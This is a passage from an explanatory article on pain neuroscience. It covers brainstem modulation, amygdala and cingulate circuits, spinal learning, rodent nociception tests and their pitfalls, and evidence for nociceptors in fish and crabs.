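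### Inhibition and facilitation from the brainstem

Melzack and Wall's theory also included control from the brain. A few years later, David Reynolds operated on rats' abdomens without a chemical anaesthetic while stimulating the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, with an electrode. The periaqueductal grey acts on the dorsal horn mainly through the rostral ventromedial medulla (RVM), a region lower in the brainstem.

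The RVM can facilitate or inhibit nociceptive signals. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* describes experiments in rats in which weak stimulation of the RVM strengthened nocifensive responses and stronger stimulation inhibited them. The usual explanation is that neurons called ON cells facilitate nociceptive transmission in the cord, while others called OFF cells suppress it. Noxious stimuli excite ON cells and inhibit OFF cells. Opioids such as morphine have the opposite effects, according to *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Spinal Cord Stimulation*. *Molecular identification of bulbospinal ON neurons by GPER*, however, describes these cells' effects on the cord as presumed.

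Suppressing nociception helps an animal flee or fight while injured. Fear reduces nociceptive responses in male mice, but *Midbrain somatostatin-expressing cells control pain-suppression during defensive states* (2026) found that activating certain cells that project from the periaqueductal grey to the RVM prevented this reduction. In people, *What goes up must come down* links placebo to descending inhibition and nocebo, the expectation of harm, to descending facilitation. The same heat can therefore produce different spinal activity depending on what the person fears or expects.

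After an injury, signals from the brainstem can keep an animal hypersensitive by amplifying nociception. The locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus involved in alertness and stress, normally helps inhibit nociception through its fibres to the spinal cord. But WashU Medicine's *Scientists identify brain’s brake that shuts off chronic pain* (2026) reports that silencing this nucleus in mice with nerve injury reduced their sensitivity to touch and heat. Deleting its mu-opioid receptors, the receptors on which morphine acts, made injured mice more sensitive, and restoring them reversed the effect. The press release calls this "turning the pain off", but the measurements it describes are of sensitivity to touch and heat.

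Xiaoke Chen's group at Stanford traced a longer loop from the spinal cord through the thalamus, cortex and brainstem and back to the cord. SciTechDaily's *Stanford Scientists Discover Hidden Brain Circuit That Fuels Chronic Pain* reports that silencing the loop stopped injured mice from overreacting to gentle touch but left their responses to immediate harm intact. Repeatedly activating it in healthy mice made them hypersensitive for weeks. Sensitisation that begins in the dorsal horn may therefore need the brain to sustain it, at least in the kinds of injury Chen's group studied.

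### Pathways to the brain

Most output neurons that project to the thalamus, the brain's main relay for sensory signals, send their fibres to the other side of the cord, so a burn on the left hand mainly activates the right side of the brain. Other output neurons project to the periaqueductal grey or the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem.

Textbooks commonly distinguish a lateral pathway from a medial one. The lateral pathway runs through the outer part of the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex, the brain's map of the body, and contributes mainly to perceiving where pain is and how intense it is. The medial pathway runs through the inner thalamus to areas such as the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and contributes more to the unpleasantness of pain. The parabrachial nucleus also sends nociceptive signals to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal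 lobe that is important in fear and in learning what to avoid.

Brain damage in people supports the separation. Damage to the somatosensory cortex can impair the ability to locate a noxious stimulus and describe its intensity without removing the aversion to it, and some patients with damage elsewhere feel pain without minding it. But the pathways overlap. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2009), in *Morphine modulation of pain processing in medial and lateral pain pathways*, recorded from both pathways at once in awake rats. Noxious heat excited neurons in all four areas they examined, and morphine at 5 milligrams per kilogram reduced the responses in each.

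The route through the thalamus carries more than sensory information. The Salk Institute's *From injury to agony* (2025) describes a group of thalamic neurons in mice that receives input from the spinal cord and appears to mediate the affective side of pain. Meng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct basolateral amygdala excitatory inputs mediate the somatosensory and aversive-affective components*, silenced two inputs to the amygdala in mice with an inflamed paw. The mice came to prefer the place where either input had been silenced, which suggests relief. Silencing the input from the insular cortex also raised the threshold for a nociceptive response, but silencing the input from the medial thalamus did not, so the thalamic input affected only the aversive component.

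### Silencing amygdala neurons in mice

Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) tested the affective component directly in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*. They mounted miniature microscopes on the heads of nine mice to watch neurons in the basolateral amygdala, the part of the amygdala that helps to assign positive or negative value to stimuli. A fluorescent protein made active neurons glow. They then applied heat, cold and pin pricks to a hind paw.

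About 24% of the active neurons belonged to a group that responded to these noxious stimuli. The more strongly this group responded, the more strongly the mouse reacted. Some of the neurons also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste or a puff of air in the face, but about 6% of all imaged neurons responded only to natural noxious stimuli.

To test whether the behaviour depended on this group of neurons, the researchers used genetically modified mice in which they could tag the neurons active during a series of pin pricks. The tagged neurons produced an artificial receptor, and a drug acting on that receptor silenced them. The mice then withdrew their paws from noxious stimuli as readily as before, but they attended less to the affected paw and made fewer attempts to escape. On a track that was painfully hot at one end and painfully cold at the other, they entered the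 noxious zones more often and stayed longer than mice given salt water instead of the drug.

The drug had no effect on pain behaviour in mice without the artificial receptor. Silencing the neurons did not change the mice's behaviour in a standard anxiety test or reduce their interest in sugar water, so it had not simply made them indifferent to everything.

After a nerve injury, a light touch activated many more neurons in the nociceptive group than before. When the researchers tagged and silenced the neurons that responded to touch in injured mice, the mice still withdrew their paws too readily, but they attended to the paw and tried to escape much less. They also almost stopped avoiding a cold floor.

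Corder and colleagues conclude that this group of neurons is necessary for the unpleasantness of pain. The experiment firmly separates withdrawal from the other protective behaviours, because silencing the neurons changed those behaviours but not withdrawal. It is a further inference that the mice stopped finding the stimulus unpleasant, since silencing could in principle have disrupted the choice of a protective action while leaving the unpleasantness intact. Rare patients with damage to the basolateral amygdala support the inference, because they can detect and distinguish noxious stimuli but do not find them unpleasant or try to avoid them.

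*Characterization of a Nociceptive Amygdala-Striatal Neural Circuit for Pain Affect* (Wojick, 2024), a thesis that Corder supervised, confirmed that the amygdala group is necessary for pain behaviour but found that it is not sufficient. It also traced the group's signals to the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in motivation. Silencing the nociceptive neurons there did not reduce pain behaviour, so the amygdala's signal probably acts through other areas too.

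In the newest follow-up, *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits*, Oswell, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested how morphine acts in the anterior cingulate cortex. They placed mice on a plate at 50°C. Without morphine, a mouse began to lick its paws about 1 second after first withdrawing one. Morphine at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, a dose too low to change withdrawal thresholds, lengthened this gap to about 7.2 seconds. Mu-opioid receptors in the cingulate cortex were necessary for this effect, which disappeared when the researchers deleted them. They were also sufficient, because in mice that lacked the receptors everywhere, putting them back in the cingulate cortex alone restored the effect.

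The team then designed a gene therapy that places an artificial inhibitory receptor in the opioid-sensitive cingulate neurons, so that a drug can silence them. In mice with nerve injuries, the therapy reduced licking, guarding and similar behaviours, as morphine does. Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy ‘switch’ may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature* in January 2026, describes the treatment as "eliminating the risk of addiction". The team has not yet tested it in people.

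### What the spinal cord can do without the brain

Sensitisation, like the withdrawal reflex in Sherrington's animals, occurs even when the spinal cord has no connection to the brain. In 1984 Wall and Woolf briefly stimulated C fibres from muscle in rats with severed spinal cords, and the withdrawal reflex remained stronger long after the stimulation ended.

The isolated cord can also learn. James Grau and his colleagues adapted a procedure that G. Adrian Horridge had developed for insects. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes how they cut a rat's spinal cord in the upper back and began training the next day. The rat lay in a tube with its hind legs hanging free and a wire taped to one paw. Whenever that leg extended, the wire touched a salt solution and completed a circuit, which shocked a leg muscle and made the leg flex. The shock stopped once the wire left the solution.

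A rat in the "master" group could therefore affect how often it received shocks. Each master had a "yoked" partner, which received a shock whenever the master did, regardless of its own leg position. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* describes a third group that received no shocks in training. After training, rats from every group received shocks only when they extended the leg.

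| Group | Shocks in training | Result in training | Result in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | Whenever its own leg extended | Held the leg flexed for longer and longer | Learned faster than unshocked rats |
| Yoked | At the same moments as its master | No such increase | Failed to learn |
| Unshocked | None | No training | Learned, but more slowly than masters |

The yoked rats are the crucial control because they received the same shocks at the same times as the masters. The shocks alone therefore cannot explain why the masters kept their legs flexed. Shock depended on leg position only for the masters. Uncontrollable shocks also impaired later learning, and the deficit lasted for more than 24 hours.

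Earlier researchers had trained intact animals with food rewards to change the size of a spinal reflex, and the change persisted after the cord was cut. But in those animals the brain had detected the relation between reflex and reward, and the cord only retained the result. Grau's group cut the cord before training, so the cord had to detect the relation itself. The cord's learning requires NMDA receptors, as does much learning in the brain.

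According to *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, the onset of the shock, not its end, reinforced the master rats' longer leg flexion. The cord may have learned to link a particular leg position with the shock that followed, without anything resembling relief when the shock stopped. *Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury* describes the rats as learning to keep the leg flexed "to reduce stimulus exposure", which suggests a search for relief that the evidence does not support.

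Rats that have learned with one hind leg learn faster with the other, so the learning is not just a local change in one leg's reflex. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a discussion of fish pain, still distinguishes it from operant learning, in which an animal acquires an arbitrary new action, such as pressing a lever, for a reward. Grau's rats only changed the timing and duration of a flexion that the shock already produced. Anyone who treats learning as a marker of pain therefore has to specify which kind of learning they mean.

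## How nociception is measured in laboratory mammals

Researchers can measure nociception in a rat or mouse by recording from nociceptors or from neurons in the spinal cord and brain, timing a reflex, filming the licking and guarding that follow, or giving the animal a choice between two places. These measures often give different results. For example, when Corder and colleagues silenced amygdala neurons in mice, paw withdrawal did not change, but the animals tried to escape much less.

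### Recording from nerves and the brain

Physiologists usually record from a single nociceptor by anaesthetising the animal, exposing a nerve and splitting it into strands so fine that the electrode picks up only one active fibre. Some instead keep a piece of skin and its nerve alive in a bath, as the naked mole-rat experimenters did. Both methods measure the fibre's threshold, its firing rate at each stimulus intensity and its conduction speed.

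The search method affects which fibres an experimenter finds. Pressing on the skin reveals only fibres that respond to pressure, so it misses the sleeping nociceptors, which electrical stimulation can find. Surgery can also inflame the tissue and sensitise the nociceptors. Even a perfect recording covers only the signal's path to the spinal cord.

Researchers use electrodes to count the spikes of individual neurons in the spinal cord and brain, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track changes in blood oxygen across whole regions. They also look for Fos, a protein that many neurons produce after a burst of activity. Hunt, Pini and Evan reported in 1987 that noxious stimulation of a rat's skin makes dorsal horn neurons produce Fos. To measure this response, researchers kill the animal an hour or two after the stimulus, stain thin slices of tissue and count the marked cells.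 The count covers thousands of neurons at once, but it doesn't show the order in which they fired, and it misses neurons that the stimulus inhibited.

Anaesthesia weakens many central responses in both laboratory mammals and people, and some drugs weaken them more than others. In awake animals, fear and movement also produce neural activity. Few neurons in the amygdala respond only to noxious stimuli, so activity there is weak evidence of nociception unless the experimenter has also tested the animal with bitter tastes, loud noises and other unpleasant stimuli.

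### The tail-flick, hot-plate and Hargreaves tests

Most laboratories measure behaviour instead, because it is cheaper and leaves the animal intact. D'Amour and Smith introduced the tail-flick test in 1941. The experimenter focuses a lamp on a rat's tail and times how long the rat takes to flick it away, typically a few seconds. If the rat has not moved by a fixed cut-off, the experimenter switches off the lamp to prevent a burn. Researchers often express a drug's effect as a percentage of the largest effect the cut-off allows:

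effect (%) = 100 × (latency with drug − latency without drug) / (cut-off − latency without drug)

If morphine lengthens the latency from 3 to 6.5 seconds and the cut-off is 10 seconds, the effect is 100 × 3.5 / 7 = 50%.

In the tail-flick test, most of the latency is the time the lamp needs to heat the skin, so the skin's starting temperature matters. If a rat flicks its tail when the skin reaches 44°C and the lamp warms the skin by 6°C per second, the rat responds after 3 seconds when the skin starts at 26°C and after 2.5 seconds when it starts at 29°C. A drug that widens the blood vessels in the tail would then seem to increase nociception, although it had only warmed the skin. The rat still flicks its tail after a surgeon has cut its spinal cord, so the test measures a spinal reflex.

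Woolfe and MacDonald's hot-plate test of 1944 requires a more organised response. The experimenter places a mouse on a surface at about 50 to 55°C and times how long it takes to lick a paw or jump. A mouse that has been on the plate before may react sooner, so repeated tests partly measure learning. The plate also heats all four paws, leaving no healthy paw for comparison.

In 1988, Hargreaves and colleagues introduced a test in which the animal stands unrestrained on a glass floor while a lamp beneath it heats one hind paw, and a sensor stops a timer when the paw moves. The experimenter can inflame one paw and use the other as a control. However, an ordinary step also stops the timer, and an animal that holds a sore paw slightly off the glass receives less heat than intended. Lamp brightness matters in all such tests because rapid heating tends to activate A-delta fibres, while slow heating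 tends to activate C fibres.

### The von Frey test

Many patients with nerve injuries are troubled by sensitivity to touch, which heat tests cannot measure. Researchers measure it in animals with von Frey filaments, a set of nylon fibres that each bend at a known force. The animal stands on a mesh floor, and the experimenter pushes a filament against the underside of a paw until the filament bends. Pushing further bends it more but barely changes the force, which researchers express in grams.

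Results are usually reported as the 50% threshold, the force at which the animal would withdraw its paw half the time. Applying every filament many times would give a full response curve, but it is slow and may sensitise the paw. Most laboratories instead use the up-down method, which the statistician W. J. Dixon developed. *Quantitative assessment of tactile allodynia in the rat paw* (Chaplan, Bach and colleagues, 1994) adapted it for rats.

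Gonzalez-Cano, Boivin and colleagues (2018), in *Up–Down Reader*, set out the steps for mice. The experimenter starts with the 0.6-gram filament. If the mouse withdraws its paw, the next filament is weaker, and if it does not, the next is stronger. This continues until the response changes, and then for four more applications, which keeps most of the testing close to the threshold. The experimenter records each withdrawal as X and each failure to withdraw as O, and calculates

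threshold in grams = 10^(Xf + k × d) / 10,000

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Xf is the number on the handle of the last filament. It is the base-10 logarithm of the filament's force in tenths of a milligram. There are 10,000 tenths of a milligram in a gram, hence the division by 10,000.
- k is a number from Dixon's table that depends on the sequence of Xs and Os. It gives the distance of the estimated threshold from the last filament, in filament steps.
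- d is the average step between neighbouring filaments, in the same logarithmic units.

Suppose the last filament has the handle number 4.31 (about 2 grams), k is −0.5 and d is 0.224. The exponent is 4.31 − (0.5 × 0.224) = 4.198. Ten to that power is about 15,780, and dividing by 10,000 gives a threshold of about 1.6 grams. The threshold is half a step below the last filament because k is −0.5.

The value of d comes from Chaplan and colleagues' eight filaments, which ran from 0.41 to 15.1 grams. This range is 1.57 logarithmic units, and dividing it by the seven steps between filaments gives 0.224. Gonzalez-Cano and colleagues use the same formula with d = 0.25 for their mouse filaments and 0.17 for their rat filaments. Using 0.17 in the example would raise the threshold to about 1.7 grams, so a laboratory that copies another's formula without checking d introduces a small error. *Von Frey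 testing revisited* (Christensen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) provides an online calculator to make the thresholds more accurate.

In rats with nerve injuries, Chaplan and colleagues found a median threshold of 1.97 grams with the full series of filaments and 2.4 grams with the up-down method. Results from the two methods correlated at 0.91, and different observers obtained similar thresholds. Uninjured rats gave more variable results, which the team attributed to extensive testing.

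Much still depends on the experimenter. According to Gonzalez-Cano and colleagues, some laboratories apply each filament once, while others apply it ten times and require withdrawal on more than half of the attempts. Experimenters can also make errors when calculating thresholds. A person using a spreadsheet formula on 672 completed record tables got 96.3% of the thresholds right in 86 minutes. The team's software, which reads the handwritten Xs and Os, got 98.8% right in 8 minutes.

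Paw withdrawal does not establish that the filament is noxious, because a mouse may also withdraw its paw when something tickles or startles it. Jones, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-vision approach for automated pain measurement at millisecond timescales*, found that three of seven inbred strains usually withdrew their paws even from a cotton swab. Someone who only counted withdrawals could conclude that these strains were unusually sensitive to pain.

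### Licking, guarding and grimacing

Licking a paw or holding it off the floor lasts longer than a reflex and requires more coordination. In the formalin test, which Dubuisson and Dennis described in 1977, the experimenter injects dilute formalin, an irritant, under the skin of a paw and times the licking, biting and lifting. These behaviours peak in the first few minutes, subside, and return for up to an hour as inflammation and central sensitisation develop. Because nobody touches the animal after the injection, the test resembles pain that continues without a new stimulus more closely than a filament test does.

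Licking a paw is better evidence than a tail flick that the brain is involved, but the brainstem alone could produce it. In 1992 Matthies and Franklin reported that rats still responded to formalin after surgery had disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem, although morphine no longer reduced the response.

These behaviours also do not appear after every injury. *Hypolocomotion, asymmetrically directed behaviors (licking, lifting, flinching, and shaking)* reports that neither the behaviours in its title nor changes in gait measure neuropathic pain in mice. The mice had a constricted nerve, and the paw on that side was more sensitive to pressure. They either had no continuing pain or had pain that did not show in their movements.

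Researchers can also score an animal's facial expression. The mouse grimace scale, introduced in 2010, relies on changes that appear when a noxious stimulus lasts for minutes or hours. In *Evaluation of Spontaneous Pain in a Monosodium Iodoacetate-Induced Mouse Model of Osteoarthritis*, observers filmed each mouse for 5 minutes and scored four features: narrowed eyes, a bulging nose, ear position and changes in the whiskers. Each feature scored 0 if absent, 1 if moderate or uncertain and 2 if obvious. A mouse with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 would average 1.

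Leach, Klaus and colleagues (2012), in *The Assessment of Post-Vasectomy Pain in Mice*, compared the scale with older methods in groups of six mice. They concluded that it appeared to detect pain after surgery as effectively as manual scoring of behaviour. But drowsy mice also narrow their eyes, so sedation can raise the score when there is no pain. An observer who knows which mice had surgery may also score them higher because they expect to see pain.

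### Scoring behaviour from high-speed video

Human observers tire, disagree about what counts as a flinch, and miss movements that last a few hundredths of a second. A rat's response to a pinprick can be over in less than a second, according to *Chronic paternal morphine exposure increases sensitivity to morphine-derived pain relief*. The eyes tighten after about 42 milliseconds, the paw begins to shake at about 70, some rats jump at about 100, and the rat turns its head to guard the paw at about 621.

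In *Development of a Mouse Pain Scale Using Sub-second Behavioral Mapping*, Abdus-Saboor, Fried and colleagues (2019) used high-speed video to distinguish paw withdrawals caused by noxious stimuli from other withdrawals. Moehring's *The Mouse Pain Scale* (2019) describes how the team touched the paws of male and female mice from two strains with a cotton swab, a moving brush, a light pinprick and a heavy pinprick. The team combined three measures into one score: how high the paw rose, how fast it rose, and how much the mouse tightened its eyes, jumped, shook the paw or guarded it. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on responses to the swab and the heavy pinprick, and used it to classify responses to three von Frey filaments.

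| Filament | Stimulations that produced a withdrawal | Classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 grams | 50% | Probably not pain-like |
| 1.4 grams | 90% | Borderline |
| 4.0 grams | 100% | Probably pain-like |

Jeffrey Mogil, a pain researcher at McGill University who was not involved, told Moehring that the results were "pretty scary". The average 50% threshold in mice is between 0.4 and 1.0 grams, depending on strain and sex. "Everybody treats these withdrawal thresholds as pain thresholds", he said. If the classifier is right, the standard baseline test in healthy mice mostly measures touch. The von Frey test would still detect allodynia after an injury, but a drug that raised a healthy mouse's threshold might just have dulled its sense of touch.

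The team also used light to activate two types of sensory fibre. Activating fibres that carry TRPV1 made all the mice withdraw their paws, and activating fibres that carry a receptor called Mrgprd made 91% of them do so. The classifier rated only the TRPV1 responses as pain-like. Painkillers lowered the score for those responses but did not make withdrawal less frequent, so counting withdrawals alone would have missed the drugs' effect.

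Jones and colleagues automated the measurements with software called PAWS. They filmed ten male mice from each of seven strains at 2,000 frames per second and applied the same four kinds of stimulus once to each mouse, which gave 280 responses. The software tracked the paw and split each movement at its first peak in height, separating the rapid withdrawal from any shaking or guarding that followed. It used the movements after the peak to classify each stimulus as harmless or noxious, and was correct in 83.5% of cases (95% confidence interval 79.1% to 87.8%), compared with about half for guessing. Accuracy was 81.3% for strains that were not in its training data.

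These figures measure how well the program recognised the stimulus. The researchers labelled every pinprick response "pain" and every swab or brush response "no pain", so if a mouse barely felt a pinprick and the program classified its response as "no pain", that would count as an error. Nobody can check the labels against an independent record of what the mouse felt, because none exists.

The software also failed to detect pain when Jones and colleagues inflamed a paw in 20 mice. The scores did not rise significantly, apparently because the mice avoided moving the swollen paw at all. The team recommends the Hargreaves or von Frey test for such injuries. Conversely, mice of an eighth strain, SJL, responded to a soft brush as if it were a pin. Many SJL mice have poor eyesight, so the touch may just have startled them.

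Jones and colleagues also used a drug to activate the amygdala's nociceptive neurons in six mice. A heavy pinprick then caused more shaking and guarding after the first peak, which is good evidence that the brain influences these movements. Rats without a connected forebrain still lick an injured paw, so the timing of the later behaviour cannot establish that it requires "some degree of conscious perception", as the team says it does.

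Jones and colleagues describe a grimace program trained on 6,000 photographs of mouse faces. *An automated rat grimace scale for the assessment of pain* (Arnold, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to rats. *Reproducible and fully automated testing of nocifensive behavior in mice* replaces the expensive camera with a cheap light sensor that detects when the paw moves. In six mice, the sensor's timings matched those from high-speed video, with an error rate below 2%.

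The newest programs analyse the whole animal. Oswell and colleagues, who published morphine experiments in 2025, developed LUPE, a deep-learning system that scores several behaviours in freely moving mice and cut the analysis from weeks to hours. *Machine Learning-Guided Video Analysis Identifies Sound-Evoked Pain-Related Behaviors* describes a method that combines measurements of grimacing and reduced movement from a single camera. The researchers first tested it on mice injected with a migraine-triggering substance, then found similar changes after intense noise. Such programs remove one source of bias by applying the same rule to every animal, but any mistake people make in deciding which behaviours indicate pain carries over into the results.

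### Place preference and place avoidance

Choice tests let researchers study pain without deciding in advance which behaviors indicate it. In conditioned place preference, an animal learns to associate a place with a drug's effect. If the drug relieves something unpleasant, the animal should later prefer that place.

King and colleagues used this method in *Unmasking the tonic-aversive state in neuropathic pain* (2009) to look for pain that continues without a stimulus. They tied off spinal nerves in one group of rats and gave another group sham surgery, which exposes the nerves without injuring them. Each rat received an injection of an inactive substance in one chamber and, hours later, a drug in a chamber with a different appearance and texture. The next day, each rat could move freely between the chambers, and the researchers measured how long it spent in each.

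Rats with a nerve injury preferred the chamber where they had received clonidine injections around the spinal cord, while the sham group showed no such preference. The same happened with ω-conotoxin, a cone-snail toxin that stops nociceptors from releasing their transmitters. The sham group is essential because many drugs, such as morphine, make even healthy rats prefer the place where they received them, whereas these two drugs were rewarding only after a nerve injury.

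Adenosine, by contrast, reversed the injured rats' sensitivity to von Frey filaments but did not produce a place preference. Normal withdrawal thresholds therefore do not show that a drug has relieved whatever the rats found unpleasant.

On the test day of a conditioned place preference experiment, nobody touches the rat's paw. The rat has to remember where it felt better and walk there, so a withdrawal reflex cannot explain its choice. Any sedative effect of the drug has also worn off by then, whereas in a hot-plate test sedation could be mistaken for pain relief. However, the test can miss a drug that relieves pain but impairs memory, or one that acts so slowly that it takes effect only after the rat has left the chamber.

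Place escape/avoidance tests use a noxious stimulus instead of relief. In the version that LaBuda and Fuchs published in 2000, a rat with one injured hind paw can move between the dark half of a box, which rats normally prefer, and the light half. Every 15 seconds the experimenter presses a stiff filament against the injured paw if the rat is in the dark half, or against the healthy hind paw if it is in the light half. Injured rats gradually move into the light half.

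These rats give up a place they prefer to avoid the stimulus, whereas a reflex would only lift the paw. LaGraize and colleagues reported in 2004 that damaging the anterior cingulate cortex reduced this avoidance in rats with nerve injuries without changing their sensitivity to filaments. That fits the cingulate's role in unpleasantness, although the damage might also have impaired learning. A drug that reduces anxiety can also complicate the test by making the light half less unpleasant.

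A simpler choice test doesn't need an experimenter to apply the stimulus. *Quantification of stimulus-evoked tactile allodynia in free moving mice* describes an arena with a chainmail floor and a smooth aluminium floor. Over 30 minutes, mice with a nerve injury preferred the aluminium, while mice given sham surgery had no strong preference. The groups were small, about five mice each, but the method is attractive because the mice control how much of the stimulus they receive.

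### Sedation, stress and the experimenter

All the behavioural tests require the animal to move, so a drug that impairs movement can seem to relieve pain even when the nociceptors are still firing strongly. Researchers often check for this by putting treated animals on a rotarod, a slowly turning rod, and timing how long they can stay on it. If the dose that lengthens the tail-flick latency also makes them fall off early, the apparent pain relief may be weakness or sedation.

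Stress is harder to exclude, because it changes nociception itself through the descending pathways from the brainstem. *RAT FACIAL MECHANICAL ALLODYNIA BEHAVIOR (VON FREY FILAMENTS) METHOD*, a protocol from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), requires time for rats to get used to a loose restrainer. Jones and colleagues put their mice in the test chambers for an hour a day on at least five days before the experiment. Getting used to the apparatus reduces the animals' fear of it, but not necessarily their fear of the experimenter.

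Sorge and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice and rats grimaced less when a man was in the room, and that a T-shirt a man had worn had a similar effect. The smell of males seems to cause stress that suppresses pain. In 2002, Chesler and colleagues analysed records of how quickly more than 8,000 mice pulled their tails out of hot water, and found that the identity of the experimenter explained more of the variation than the genetic strain of the mouse. Comparisons within one laboratory can still be valid if the same person tests every group without knowing which animals received the drug being tested, but thresholds from different laboratories are much harder to compare.

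### Drugs that failed in patients

According to Jones and colleagues, only a handful of the targets that showed promise in rodents have led to new treatments. The best-known failures are drugs that block the receptor for substance P, a transmitter involved in wind-up. They reduced responses to noxious stimuli in several animal tests but mostly failed to relieve pain in human trials during the 1990s. Doctors now use one of them, aprepitant, against nausea from chemotherapy.

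A second example is Pfizer's PF-04457845, which blocks an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. In rats, it reduced the sensitivity of an inflamed paw. But when Huggins and colleagues (2012) gave it to people with osteoarthritis of the knee, it relieved pain no better than a placebo. The dose was high enough to block the enzyme almost completely, and the trial was able to detect pain relief, since naproxen, an ordinary anti-inflammatory drug, did relieve pain in it.

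One likely reason for such failures is that the tests measure the wrong symptom. According to *Deep Learning‐Based Quantification of Spontaneous Pain Behaviours in Mice*, 15% to 50% of patients have stimulus-evoked pain, whereas nearly all report spontaneous pain. A withdrawal threshold does not directly measure spontaneous pain, as King and colleagues' adenosine result illustrates. The animals are also typically young and inbred, and researchers often test them days or weeks after an injury, while many patients are older and have had pain for years.

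Defenders of reflex tests reply that the tests have also identified drugs that work. Morphine lengthens tail-flick latencies, and gabapentin reduces sensitivity to von Frey filaments after nerve injury. Ziconotide, a synthetic form of ω-conotoxin, reduces both withdrawal responses in rats and severe chronic pain in people. A drug can fail in patients because its target matters less in humans than in rats, and a better behavioural test in rats would not have predicted that failure.

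Direct evidence also links withdrawal thresholds to human pain. In *A comparative behavioural study of mechanical hypersensitivity in 2 pain models*, Reitz et al. (2016) compared rats after a nerve injury with human volunteers. They concluded that a rat's withdrawal threshold for a probe 0.2 millimetres wide could stand in for human sensitivity to mechanical pain if laboratories standardise the probe's size and shape. This supports using the tests to study hyperalgesia and allodynia, which are real symptoms even if many patients have others that trouble them more.

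Reflexes and longer-lasting behaviour share some circuitry. The neuroscientist Qiufu Ma told IASP that one group of dorsal horn neurons, which contain somatostatin, drives both the withdrawal reflex and sustained licking after a noxious mechanical stimulus. A drug that quietens these neurons should reduce both, so a reflex test would be a reasonable first screen for it. The test could miss a drug that acts mainly in the cingulate cortex or amygdala.

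## Nociception in fish, crustaceans, molluscs, insects and worms

Rats and mice are close relatives of humans, and their nervous systems follow the same plan. Flies and octopuses last shared an ancestor with humans roughly 550 million years ago. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, while the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302. All these animals pull away from things that injure them, but researchers have studied some much more closely than others. They have recorded from individual nociceptors in trout and traced much of the wiring that links nociceptors to behaviour in fruit fly larvae, but in bumblebees they have mostly watched behaviour.

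### Acid and bee venom in rainbow trout

Anatomists had found bare nerve endings in fish skin by 1971 but did not know what the endings detected. Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003), in *Do fishes have nociceptors?*, recorded from the trigeminal nerve, which serves the head, in anaesthetised rainbow trout. Of 58 receptors on the face and head, 22 responded to both pressure and temperatures above 40°C, and 18 of these also responded to dilute acetic acid. These polymodal nociceptors resembled those of mammals, except that most had A-delta fibres, while most of those in mammals have C fibres.

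The team also injected acetic acid or bee venom into the lips of anaesthetised trout. One control group was injected with salt water and another was only anaesthetised and handled. After waking, the fish given acid or venom beat their gill covers faster and rocked from side to side, and those given acid also rubbed their lips on the gravel. The fish given acid or venom took nearly three hours to start feeding again, compared with about 1 hour 20 minutes in both control groups. The needle wound alone cannot explain the longer delay, because the salt water group was injected too.

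Rose (2014) does not dispute that trout have nociceptors but argues that the behavioural test is badly flawed. Acid injected into a lip almost certainly leaks over the gills, where it irritates the tissue and stimulates receptors for taste and smell. The gill covers might therefore beat faster even without a signal from nociceptors in the lip. A fluorescent dye in the injection would show how much acid leaks. Rocking may just be the unsteadiness of a fish recovering from anaesthesia. The trout given venom did not rub their lips, though they should have if rubbing is a response to nociception.

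Newby and Stevens repeated the acid test in 2008 on trout that they restrained but did not anaesthetise. The gill covers again beat faster, but the fish did not rock or rub, and they ate at the first opportunity, 15 minutes after the injection. Sneddon (2009), in *The effects of the acetic acid “pain” test*, replied that the acid was so concentrated (5%) that no nociceptive signal would have reached the brain. Rose countered that Sneddon's group had used 5% and 10% acid in carp.

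But those carp hardly rubbed or rocked, which fits Sneddon's explanation. Goldfish given 0.7% acid in the cheek darted off at once, then rubbed against the tank wall for more than an hour. Their darting shows they were not anaesthetised, so rubbing is not just an after-effect of anaesthesia, at least in goldfish. Nobody has ruled out leakage in the trout, so the nerve recordings are much better evidence of nociception than the behaviour.

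### Shock avoidance and nerve recordings in crabs

Robert Elwood's laboratory in Belfast began by looking for behaviour that was not a reflex. It defined a reflex as a short-term reaction that takes no account of the animal's other needs. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* explains that sceptics had long dismissed pain in invertebrates because they believed the animals' responses were purely reflexes.

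In 2013 Magee and Elwood tested 90 shore crabs, which prefer dark places, in a brightly lit tank with two dark shelters. Some crabs received an electric shock in the first shelter they entered. Most crabs returned to the same shelter on the second trial, and the shocked crabs received another shock there. On the third trial most of the twice-shocked crabs switched shelters, while the unshocked crabs tended to keep their original choice. Over ten trials, a growing proportion of the crabs that entered the shock shelter walked back out into the light.

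The unshocked crabs show that the others did not switch merely out of habit or boredom. In a final test, swapping the visual markers above the shelters made no difference, but crabs placed in the tank facing the other way entered the shock shelter. They had evidently learned which way to walk, not what the dangerous shelter looked like. This is still more than a withdrawal reflex, because the shock itself does not trigger walking to the other shelter.

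Electric shock is a poor stimulus for studying nociception because it excites nerve fibres directly, whether or not they are nociceptors. A crab that avoids a shelter where it was shocked might be reacting to a strong but harmless sensation. Evidence from natural stimuli was therefore important, and in crayfish it was mixed. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, Puri and Faulkes brushed acid or alkali onto the tips of crayfish antennules (the smaller pair of feelers) and found no consistent response in the nerve. Capsaicin had no effect on the antennal neurons either, but that is weak evidence against nociceptors, because birds have nociceptors but are insensitive to capsaicin. The same researchers later found crayfish receptors that responded to high temperatures but not to low ones.

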